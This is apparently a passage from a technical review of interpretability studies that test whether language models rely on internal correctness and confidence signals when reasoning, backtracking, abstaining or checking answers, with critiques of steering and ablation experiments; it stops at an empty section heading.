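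The first step of the trace above is not a dead end, although they use it as their example of one. From 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, 3 × 10 = 30 and 50 ÷ 10 = 5, which gives 30 − 5 = 25 and then 450 − 25 = 425. They describe the reachability labels as exact, and the error may be only in the illustration. If the labels contain similar errors, the reachability probes were trained on noisy data, though the final-answer labels would be unaffected.

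The model was a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. It learned the format from about 7 million exploratory traces and then the task from about 800,000 worked solutions. It solved 71 per cent of its test problems, which left plenty of wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Part of the rise in its correctness signal to an AUROC of about 0.94 is expected, because by the end of the trace the text shows whether the search has hit the target.

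The candidate steering directions came from probe weights, differences between class averages, and direct optimisation. Direct optimisation freezes the model and searches for the vector that most increases the probability of a correct final solution when added to the hidden state.

This method avoids the concern that probes and models may rely on different features, because it searches directly for a vector that improves the output. However, the optimisation kept the text the model had already written fixed and adjusted only the probability of the final solution. The resulting vector may therefore help the model write up the right solution without helping it search for one.

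They added these directions to individual attention heads, to groups of heads and to other parts of the model, with several strengths and at different points in the trace. Each test compared steered and unsteered runs on the same problems. These are the results for three of the settings, including the two with the most improvements in the main comparison of attention heads:

| Direction | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Problems | p-value |
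|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 5 | 4 | 256 | 1.00 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | 256 | 0.73 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | 256 | 0.34 |

The p-values come from a sign test. If steering has no systematic effect, each changed answer is equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would then occur about 34 per cent of the time, so even the row with the worst result is not evidence of harm. Direct optimisation gave a net gain of two problems, or 0.8 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval of −1.4 to +3.0. This rules out a large benefit at this setting, but not a small one.

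Choosing heads where correct and incorrect traces differed most worked no better than choosing heads at random. If the direction guided the model towards correct answers, reversing it should lead the model away from them, but reversal made no consistent difference. Steering at more points in the trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Nwadike and colleagues compared steering strengths on just 16 validation problems per setting, so they may have missed the best strengths.

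The paper makes a good case that steering along correctness directions has little effect on this model's accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the model needs those directions. Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state in every trace, so the differences between traces at that point stay the same, and a probe would rank the traces as before. Later layers can still use all the information about correctness. Steering did affect the model's behavior, changing how much it wrote and how often it backtracked.

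Interventions in this literature almost always fail to improve accuracy. An exception is *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026), which proposes making a model more reliable by steering individual neurons whose activity predicts correct reasoning. This is a narrower intervention than pushing along a general correctness direction, and it might succeed where that fails.

### When pushing towards "wrong" does harm

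Unlike the other steering studies, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* found that pushing a model towards "fail" lowered accuracy more than pushing it towards "pass". The model was DiffuCoder-7B, which writes a program by filling in masked positions over several rounds. The researchers steered it along the difference between passing and failing programs and, for comparison, along ten random directions of the same length. Without steering, 43.3 per cent of its programs passed their tests, compared with 42.9 per cent with random directions, 38.8 per cent with a push towards "pass" and 29.8 per cent with a push towards "fail". In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 with a push towards "pass" and 5 with a push towards "fail".

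Pushes of the same size in random directions did not do the same damage, so the model is sensitive to this direction in particular. Yuan and colleagues could not show this, and it is evidence against the view that correctness directions have no connection to what a model does.

This still doesn't show that the model uses a judgement about its own code. The direction may include ordinary features of working programs, such as a properly updated loop variable, and a push towards "fail" would then suppress features that the model needs to write any working program. The researchers give a similar explanation: a disturbance can spoil good code, but fixing bad code requires an edit suited to the particular bug, which a general push towards "pass" cannot supply.

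Another of their experiments, by contrast, suggests that the model does not depend on correctness information in the form that the probe reads. Adding random noise to the hidden states made the probe much less accurate, but the share of passing programs stayed comparatively stable. If the model depended on that form of the information, both should have declined. But the noise only weakened the signal, and a part of the model that combines many hidden states could be more robust to noise than a single linear probe.

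### Large losses from zeroing a few numbers

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) come closest to showing that models need their correctness signals to reason well. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict, from the hidden state at each token, whether the finished answer would be correct. They ranked the numbers in the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them. The probe predicted success about as well with only the top 1 per cent, which they call value neurons, as it did with all of them.

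To test whether the model needs these numbers, the researchers set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. This removed roughly 36 of the 3,584 numbers in its hidden state. They compared this with zeroing equal shares chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the model's weights, or by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter least. The unedited model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

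| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Highest Wanda scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

These losses are far larger than any in the direction-deletion studies, and the controls are better. The losses also look selective. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on GSM8K and 16 on ARC, but it raised accuracy by 4 points on one test of factual recall and lowered it by 3 on another.

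Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, with good reason. Zeroing a number deletes everything the model stores in it, whereas removing a direction takes out only one combination of numbers. Some numbers in a hidden state are consistently very large, and later computations may depend on them for reasons unrelated to correctness. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons out of more than a billion made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse completely. Xu and colleagues leave open how far their value neurons overlap with the consistently large numbers in the hidden state.

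Two of their results count against a general collapse. The probe for the next token used the same architecture and selection procedure, but it selected almost entirely different numbers, and removing them did no harm. If probes just selected large numbers, the two probes should have had many in common. Factual recall also survived, whereas a broken model should fail at it, as the models did in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. But the recall tests covered only layer 2, where the damage to reasoning was mildest, so we don't know whether recall would survive at layer 5, where accuracy on MATH500 fell almost to zero.

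The difference between reasoning and recall could also come from answer length. Suppose the edit adds a 0.3 per cent chance, at each token, of an error that makes the final answer wrong. A five-token factual answer would avoid such an error 98.5 per cent of the time, but a 300-token solution would avoid one only about 41 per cent of the time. The edit would then seem to harm reasoning specifically, although it degraded every token equally. A fairer comparison would use a long task that doesn't require reasoning, such as copying out a passage.

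*Soft Reasoning* (2025) reports another large drop in accuracy that is similarly ambiguous. For each problem, the researchers masked the 5 per cent of neurons that were more active in the model's correct attempts than in its incorrect ones. Accuracy fell from 62 to 13 per cent, but only to 42 per cent when they masked the same number of neurons at random. Because they chose the neurons separately for each problem, many may have encoded part of that problem's solution, such as an intermediate result, which the model would need even if it used no signal of correctness.

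The value neurons may similarly carry the model's understanding of the problem, which would also predict success and whose removal would make the model fail. A refit check would help to separate this possibility from a need for the correctness signal itself, but the main experiments by Xu and colleagues don't include one. Although 1 per cent of the hidden state is enough to predict correctness, the other 99 per cent may also be informative. If a new probe trained on the rest did just as well, the accuracy losses would not show that the model needs to know whether its answer is right.

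## Does internal confidence decide when a model backtracks, stops or abstains?

A model might use its correctness signal to decide whether to recheck an answer, stop or abstain, even if it doesn't need the signal to get answers right. Experiments in 2026 changed all three decisions by pushing hidden states towards confidence or doubt. Only one study of these decisions clearly reports an ablation, and deleting the relevant directions had a weaker effect there.

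Most of these studies define confidence as the model's rating of its answer or the probability it gives that answer. A direction fitted to either measure may carry a correctness signal, but it will also carry whatever makes a model confident when it is wrong.

### How often does a reasoning model change its answer?

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. The researchers took up to 200 problems from each of three mathematics sets (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice sets on science and general knowledge (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Each model wrote four traces per problem, and the researchers kept those that reached a final answer.

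They then located the answer proposals, which are sentences where the model states an answer and could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is 12" is not.

| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Average proposals in all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
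| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The models typically proposed the same answer five to nine times before they stopped. They did not necessarily change their answers more often on hard problems. On AIME, 107 of Olmo's 113 traces contained a single answer.

The next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or a similar backtracking word after 52 to 62 per cent of proposals in the middle of a trace, but after less than 2 per cent of final proposals.

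If a trace contains only one distinct answer, stopping at the first proposal would have given the same final answer, which limits how much accuracy can depend on when the model stops. The repetition doesn't prove that the checks were useless, since a model may need to check an answer to confirm it. A model can also make and correct errors before it proposes any answer.

### From a confidence rating to a direction

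At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for 8 and 0.4 for 9 give a rating of 8.4.

These ratings were only weakly related to stopping. The rank correlation between a proposal's rating and whether it was the final one was 0.15. It could not have exceeded 0.59, because far more proposals come mid-trace than at the end. Among proposals in the same trace, the correlation was 0.22, out of a possible 0.57. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the overall correlation was 0.01.

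To find a confidence direction, the researchers took 100 proposals rated above the median and 100 rated below it. The direction was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the rating prompt.

The researchers made a commitment direction in the same way, from final and mid-trace proposals. They then added or subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the confidence rating and the probability that a backtracking word immediately follows a proposal. The table gives the difference in each outcome between adding and subtracting the direction.

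| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the direction fitted on commitment did, but the commitment direction had little effect on the ratings. The two directions were nearly perpendicular.

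The words that each direction promotes in Olmo suggest a possible reason. The confidence direction promotes words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction promotes "However" and "But" at one end, and the start of the marker that closes the reasoning trace at the other. The commitment direction may therefore act mainly on the choice of the next word, while the confidence direction may change something that affects both the rating and the decision to backtrack.

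Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the direction might only have represented how far through the trace the model was. Cheng and colleagues tested this by matching the high- and low-confidence proposals for position. This removed 83 per cent of the difference in position, but the direction computed from the matched proposals kept 89 per cent of the effect on backtracking. They didn't compare the confidence direction with random ones, but there is no reason to expect a random direction to raise backtracking when subtracted and lower it when added in all three models.

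The pushes in this test were very large, with the added vector the same length as the average hidden state at that point. Even so, making "Wait" less likely did not reliably make the model stop. At mid-trace proposals where the model would normally backtrack, a push towards confidence lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but raised the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens by only 10 to 26 points. Adding a confident sentence to the text raised that share by 16 to 44 points.

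### Changing the length of the trace

In a more realistic test, Cheng and colleagues let the model continue from a proposal and added a weaker push at every new token. The changes in length and proposals below are for mid-trace proposals only, while the changes in accuracy combine mid-trace and final proposals.

| Model | Push towards | Change in tokens | Change in further proposals | Change in accuracy (points) |
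|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Confidence | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Doubt | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Doubt | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Doubt | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

On average, traces became 1,323 tokens shorter with a push towards confidence and 2,511 tokens longer with a push towards doubt.

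In one GSM8K problem, the extra tokens left the answer unchanged. The task is to work out how much Carrie paid for lunch if she spent 140 quarters and three-fifths of ten $20 notes. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had correctly worked out $35 + $120 = $155. Without steering, it gave this answer and stopped. When steered towards doubt, it gave the same answer, then went back over the problem and started reasoning again.

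The changes in accuracy are small partly because the researchers looked for push strengths that kept accuracy close to normal. Doubling Qwen's push towards doubt, for example, lowered its accuracy by 41 points. In addition, nearly half of the proposals were final ones, after which the model was about to stop anyway. If all the changes came from mid-trace proposals, the effect on accuracy there would be about twice as large as the table shows.

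Steering from the start of the trace reduced accuracy somewhat more. A small push towards confidence shortened traces by 15 per cent for Olmo, 8 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points respectively, although only Olmo's loss was clearly distinguishable from chance. When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, traces were still 3 to 10 per cent shorter, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points in any model. They suggest that too much confidence early on prevents useful backtracking at important steps. If so, confidence may matter more for accuracy before the model proposes its first answer than afterwards.

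### Why accuracy barely changes

Further reasoning can rescue a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Cheng and colleagues measured both effects on problems where the model was capable of reaching either result. They took wrong proposals on problems where the model had proposed the right answer at some point in its traces, and right proposals on problems where at least one trace had ended with a wrong answer. They sampled four continuations from each proposal. These are the totals for the three models:

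| Push towards | Wrong proposals that ended right (of 744) | Right proposals that ended wrong (of 652) | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 121 (16%) | 58 (9%) | 63 |
| Doubt | 136 (18%) | 73 (11%) | 63 |
| Confidence | 97 (13%) | 45 (7%) | 52 |

Pushing the model towards doubt led it to correct 15 more wrong answers, but also to replace 15 more right answers with wrong ones. Pushing it towards confidence led it to correct 24 fewer wrong answers and replace 13 fewer right ones. That is a net loss of 11 right answers out of almost 1,400 answers, which is too small a difference to be sure of. On most other problems, the model would have kept the same answer however long it continued.

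This can be written as a formula. Let q be the share of proposals that are right, r the chance that further reasoning fixes a wrong one, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Compared with stopping immediately, continuing changes accuracy by

(1 − q)r − qs

Steering adds the same vector after right and wrong proposals, so it tends to raise or lower r and s together. To improve accuracy, the model would have to continue more often after wrong proposals and stop more often after right ones. Zhang and colleagues' external probe, unlike steering, made that kind of distinction when it chose where to end a trace.

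Ablation would instead remove the differences in confidence between proposals, so the model would be less able to continue only when it needs to. The loss in accuracy would depend on how well those differences normally identify wrong proposals. The ratings correlate only weakly with stopping, which suggests that the drop might be modest, but they may capture only part of the model's internal confidence.

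### Confidence falls just before a model backtracks

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without asking the model to rate its confidence. They took the idea of value from reinforcement learning, where it means the reward an agent can expect from its current position.

The researchers used 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 for satisfying the rule and −1 for failing, and eventually works out what it is. The player might then write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Success is assured once the dash is written. To get the value axis, the researchers averaged Qwen's hidden states over the tokens after the dash, subtracted the average over the tokens before it, and repeated this across the conversations.

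At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95, even for rules it had not been fitted on. However, the tokens after the rule is satisfied always come later in the paragraph, so an axis that partly tracked position could also separate the groups well.

Qwen wrote ten traces for each of 455 AIME problems, and 1,584 of the 4,550 traces contained a backtracking phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These traces had lower positions on the value axis than traces of similar length without such phrases. The position also fell sharply just before the model backtracked. This timing is consistent with low confidence triggering backtracking, but something else, such as an odd intermediate result, could have caused both.

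The axis also predicted how Qwen would judge its own answers. Before Qwen said whether an answer was correct, the axis separated the problems on which Qwen was confident from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. The AUROC measures how well the axis matches Qwen's stated belief, which may be wrong.

A test on programming problems suggests that the axis responds to more than correctness. Values along it tended to be higher for working programs than for versions with bugs. But the axis distinguished the working programs even more clearly from versions that still worked but were harder to read, because every variable name had been shortened to a single letter.

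Steering Qwen towards high value on the axis made it less likely to backtrack and more likely to predict that a partial trace would reach the right answer, while steering it towards low value had the opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis causally influences whether the model continues or changes course. However, their causal evidence comes from steering, and they do not report deleting the axis.

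Another of their experiments changed the model's position on the axis without adding a vector. They trained 50 versions of Qwen to choose a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest value in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards. When the researchers asked 20 of the trained models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Positive steering had the same effect. Other words made little difference, and words that models had learned to avoid made the programs longer.

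This experiment is closer to normal use than steering, because an ordinary word in the text changed both the axis and the model's behaviour. However, training might have connected the word to shorter programs in a way that doesn't involve the axis. Also, the experiment measured how much the model explained its code, not whether it rechecked an answer.

### Declining to answer

A decision to abstain is easier to study because it doesn't require a long trace. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested models on factual questions with four possible answers. In the first round, the models had to choose one. The measure of confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to match how often the model was right. In the second round, the models could also abstain.

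GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its first-round confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty. At 77 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Although confidence predicted abstention, GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy was 63.7 per cent when it had to answer every question and 69.1 per cent on the questions it chose to answer. Its measured confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers were roughly normally distributed, answering only the 43 per cent of questions with the highest confidence would have given over 90 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o's decisions therefore reflected only part of the information in its answer probabilities.

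The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. They built the direction from questions that the model answered correctly, contrasting those where it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining with those where it did so only weakly. The pushes were at most 6 per cent of the average length of the hidden state, much smaller than Cheng and colleagues' single-token pushes. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence.

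Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2 per cent when it was steered toward low confidence to 53.7 per cent when it was steered toward high confidence. As with trace length, steering strongly affected how often the model acted but had a much smaller effect on how well it chose when to act.

The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and another 26 per cent to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is hard to interpret. Gemma always selected the option with the highest probability, so a shift in probability away from the abstain option is almost the same as a decision not to abstain. The steering direction may also partly represent a tendency to choose the abstain option, because the researchers used that option's probability to construct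 it.

The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. With the first version of these instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. A model may therefore have a usable confidence signal but act on it only when the instructions are worded in certain ways.

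*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) distinguishes two directions in Gemma 4, one representing the confidence the model reports and the other the confidence implied by its answer probabilities. After the overlap between them was removed, steering along either one still changed how often the model abstained. If the model normally uses both, deleting only one might have little effect.

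### Does the model use the direction when nobody pushes it?

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't show how much a model normally uses a direction. For example, steering along the confidence direction affected backtracking more in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B than in the other two models. Yet in that model's unsteered traces, a proposal's position along the direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped there.

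| Model | Correlation with stopping (maximum 0.87) | Correlation with backtracking probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.49 | −0.68 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | −0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.00 | −0.46 |

When confidence along this direction was higher, Olmo and Qwen were more likely to stop, and all three models were less likely to continue with "Wait" or a similar word. These correlations make it more plausible that the models use the direction, but finishing a check could also raise confidence and separately cause the model to stop. Confidence is not the only influence, because the models occasionally settled for an answer after remarking on how long they had spent.

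Ablation provides a more direct test. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, identifies directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that track how uncertain the model is between the answers to factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions were related to the model's stated confidence and to whether it delegated a question instead of answering. Steering along them changed how often it delegated. Deleting them had weaker and more selective effects, and the researchers conclude that the directions can influence delegation but are "not uniquely necessary".

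The model may still need the information. It may hold another copy of its uncertainty, which Gemma 4's two directions suggest is possible. Alternatively, these directions may play only a small role in normal delegation, and steering may exaggerate it. Only a fuller erasure, confirmed by a refit check, could distinguish these explanations.

In a related study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to either answer or delegate. The model's stated confidence then matched its uncertainty more closely, although the training labels contained no confidence ratings. Intervening on the confidence directions changed what the model reported but left its answer accuracy largely intact. This suggests that the model may need these directions to report its confidence but not to answer.

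An ablation could also change which questions a model delegates without changing its average delegation rate. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It delegates 30, including 25 it would have got wrong. After an ablation, it still delegates 30 but chooses them at random, so only about 15 are questions it would have got wrong. The delegation rate alone would not show that the model has lost its ability to choose which questions to delegate.

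*Nudgeability* (2026) uses a measure that would detect this difference. The researchers insert expressions of confidence or doubt into a reasoning trace and record whether the model delegates to a tool. They then check whether any extra delegation falls on problems the model fails without help, and whether delegation drops on problems it can solve. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models follow these confidence signals "without tracking their own competence". Researchers could apply the same measure after ablating the model's own signal.

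## What fails when the parts of a model that check answers are switched off?

An experimenter can also switch off an attention head or erase everything the model holds at one token. These edits are cruder than deleting a direction because they remove whatever else the head or token carries, but they have given the most direct evidence so far of what a model needs to check an answer.

### A puzzle with a verdict after every attempt

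Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a smaller version of the puzzle that Nwadike and colleagues used, with three or four numbers instead of six. The model earned rewards for reaching the right answer and for setting out its reasoning in a required format, and its traces became very uniform. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it tries one combination after another and labels each:

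- 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 (not 28)
- 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 (not 28)
- 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 (this works)

The model then stops and gives its answer. The word after the opening bracket, "this" or "not", marks the attempt as correct or incorrect, and it always appears in a predictable place.

Lee and colleagues searched for the parts of the model that produce the verdict in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the verdict from the hidden state just before it. Accuracy was usually above 90 per cent after the first few layers.
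2. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state. They picked the stored vectors that best matched the probe's two directions. In the later layers, many of these promote words such as "success" and "correct", or "failed" and "incorrect".
3. They looked for attention heads that put at least 10 per cent of their attention on the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 did so.
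4. They ranked these heads by how strongly each would activate the "success" vectors, then switched them off one by one until the model no longer recognised its solutions. Three heads, all in layer 17, were enough.

The main test used 300 problems on which the model had originally found a solution and recognised it. The researchers switched off the heads whenever the model was about to write a verdict. As a baseline, they switched off random sets of the same number of heads. With all 33 heads switched off, or only the three, the model nearly always failed to accept its solution. It wrote "not" after a correct calculation and went on trying other combinations.

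The heads worked normally while the model was calculating, and Lee and colleagues counted only cases in which a solution appeared in the trace. The fact that the model still found solutions therefore doesn't show that it can search without the heads. In practice, switching them off also prevents the model from giving an answer, because it answers only after accepting an attempt. The model therefore needs the heads to control the trace and, on this task, to answer accurately. The test runs lasted only 100 tokens, so the claim that the model would continue indefinitely goes a little beyond the evidence.

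### What do the three heads contribute?

The heads bring in information from the target number. An attempt is right only if its result equals the target, so a model that can't read the target can't check its attempts. The experiment shows that surprisingly few heads are critical when the model gives its verdict, but not that the model depends on a stored judgement of correctness. Testing that would require removing only the judgement and leaving the target readable.

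In another intervention, the team switched off 50 "success" vectors in each layer of the second half of the model. The probability of "this" after a correct solution fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives different figures in different places), but "this" remained the most likely word. Switching off the "failure" vectors as well had a larger effect. Those vectors should be inactive when a solution is right, but the model's activation function gives inactive units a slightly negative value instead of zero, so they add a small negative amount of "failure", which pushes the hidden state towards "success". The verdict therefore has several sources, and some of those sources remain after the vectors that most resemble the probe are removed.

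The choice of heads isn't unique either. When Lee and colleagues ranked the heads in other ways, they usually had to switch off 8 to 17. Of the original three heads, one from layer 17 appears in every set, but each of the other two is missing from at least one. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found a critical component, not the whole circuit.

The effect was less concentrated in two other models, which saw five worked examples of the puzzle in the prompt. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, before reinforcement learning, switching off the heads that attend to the target still disrupted nearly every verdict, but switching off the three heads had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that training strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

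In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the corresponding set contained 552 of 1,920 heads, and the smallest effective subset reported had 351. Even then, the model usually recovered. It would label a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With a stricter threshold for choosing heads, the intervention fully succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of cases and partly succeeded in 25 per cent. With a looser threshold, the model often abandoned the format of the worked examples. A few heads can therefore be critical in a small specialised model, while a larger model may have other ways to reach the same verdict.

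Most reasoning problems don't state the result in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but some models seem to check ordinary sums by comparing numbers in the text. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters as they judged short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." All four relied heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, which check whether the numbers in a solution match. This comparison would miss the error if the solution said 16 both times. The heads work in the lower to middle layers, before the model has fully computed the sum, so switching them off would remove a check on consistency more than a judgement of correctness.

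### Two positions that hold the same information

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested necessity by token position. Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions without showing any reasoning. In a new prompt, it then saw each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to say whether the answer was correct, Y or N. The researchers concentrated on two tokens:

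- LAT, the last answer token, is the final token of the answer itself.
- PANL, the post-answer newline, is the line break immediately after it.

A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at PANL can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to check the answer. Even so, a probe at PANL distinguished the wrong answers Gemma would reject from those it would accept, with an AUROC of at least 0.89.

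To measure error detection, the researchers used d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a standard statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right answers that the model accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that accepts 84 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. If it accepts both at the same rate, d′ is 0, whatever that rate is. This matters for Gemma, which rarely rejects its own answers. Across all of the roughly 7,200 questions, it accepted 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.67.

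The interventions used 1,000 questions, on which d′ was 1.17 before any changes. The researchers first corrupted the answer by replacing the initial vectors of its tokens with averages from other trials. This left the question intact but removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and d′ fell to 0.09. If the model's tendency to accept an answer is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, this corresponds to a drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.53.

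They then ran the corrupted prompt again, but copied in the hidden state from the clean run at one token and one layer. Restoring LAT at layer 15 fully recovered error detection. Restoring PANL at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the last token of the prompt worked at layer 35. Restoring either of two tokens shortly after PANL had no effect at any layer, although probes could read the coming verdict from them too.

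PANL is therefore sufficient for a good deal of error detection when the answer is unavailable elsewhere. To find out whether it is necessary, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the hidden state at PANL, LAT or both with an average from other trials, one layer at a time. These are the results at the two layers where they give figures for both edits:

| Position wiped | d′, layer 27 | d′, layer 28 |
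|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| PANL | 1.14 to 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.26 |
| LAT | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| LAT and PANL | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Wiping PANL changed d′ by at most 0.06 when LAT was intact, but lowered it by about 0.5 when LAT was also wiped. This suggests that Gemma does use the information at PANL and that LAT normally makes up for its loss, much as a second copy inside one hidden state can. Here, though, a refit check at PANL would have missed the surviving copy because it was at a different token.

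Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. At layer 15, d′ was 0.93 after wiping LAT and 0.45 after wiping both positions. Wiping PANL alone changed d′ by at most 0.14 at any layer.

It is less certain that the two positions share a judgement of the answer. LAT is part of the answer, so wiping it also removes what Gemma is supposed to judge. Kumaran and colleagues consider PANL a cleaner site for that reason, but they restored its entire hidden state, which may include a copy of the answer. Later layers could then have judged the answer afresh. Restoring only the component along the probe's direction would help show whether PANL supplied a judgement or a copy of the answer.

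The researchers also measured only the Y or N verdict in these interventions. In the unedited runs, Gemma could then give a second answer. Of its wrong answers, it changed 97 per cent of those it had rejected and 27 per cent of those it had accepted, and accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. If losing the signal only stopped Gemma from revising, accuracy would fall by 3.7 points. The researchers didn't measure second answers after an ablation, so its real effect on accuracy is unknown.

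### Backups that start working after the damage

PANL and LAT hold their information at the same time when the model runs normally. A model can also have parts that contribute little until another part fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this in a well-studied circuit that picks the right name to finish a sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The table shows how many logits each group of heads adds to the right name's lead over the wrong one.

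| Heads | Intact model | After removing the three main heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.07 |

The main heads supplied more than the right name's whole lead, but removing them reduced that lead by only about a tenth, because the backups tripled their contribution and the remaining heads stopped reducing the lead. If a model's error checking has backups like these, switching off the heads that normally do the checking could leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Similar compensation might explain R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's recoveries on CountDown, though Lee and colleagues didn't test for it.

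### An agent that acts well without knowing how well

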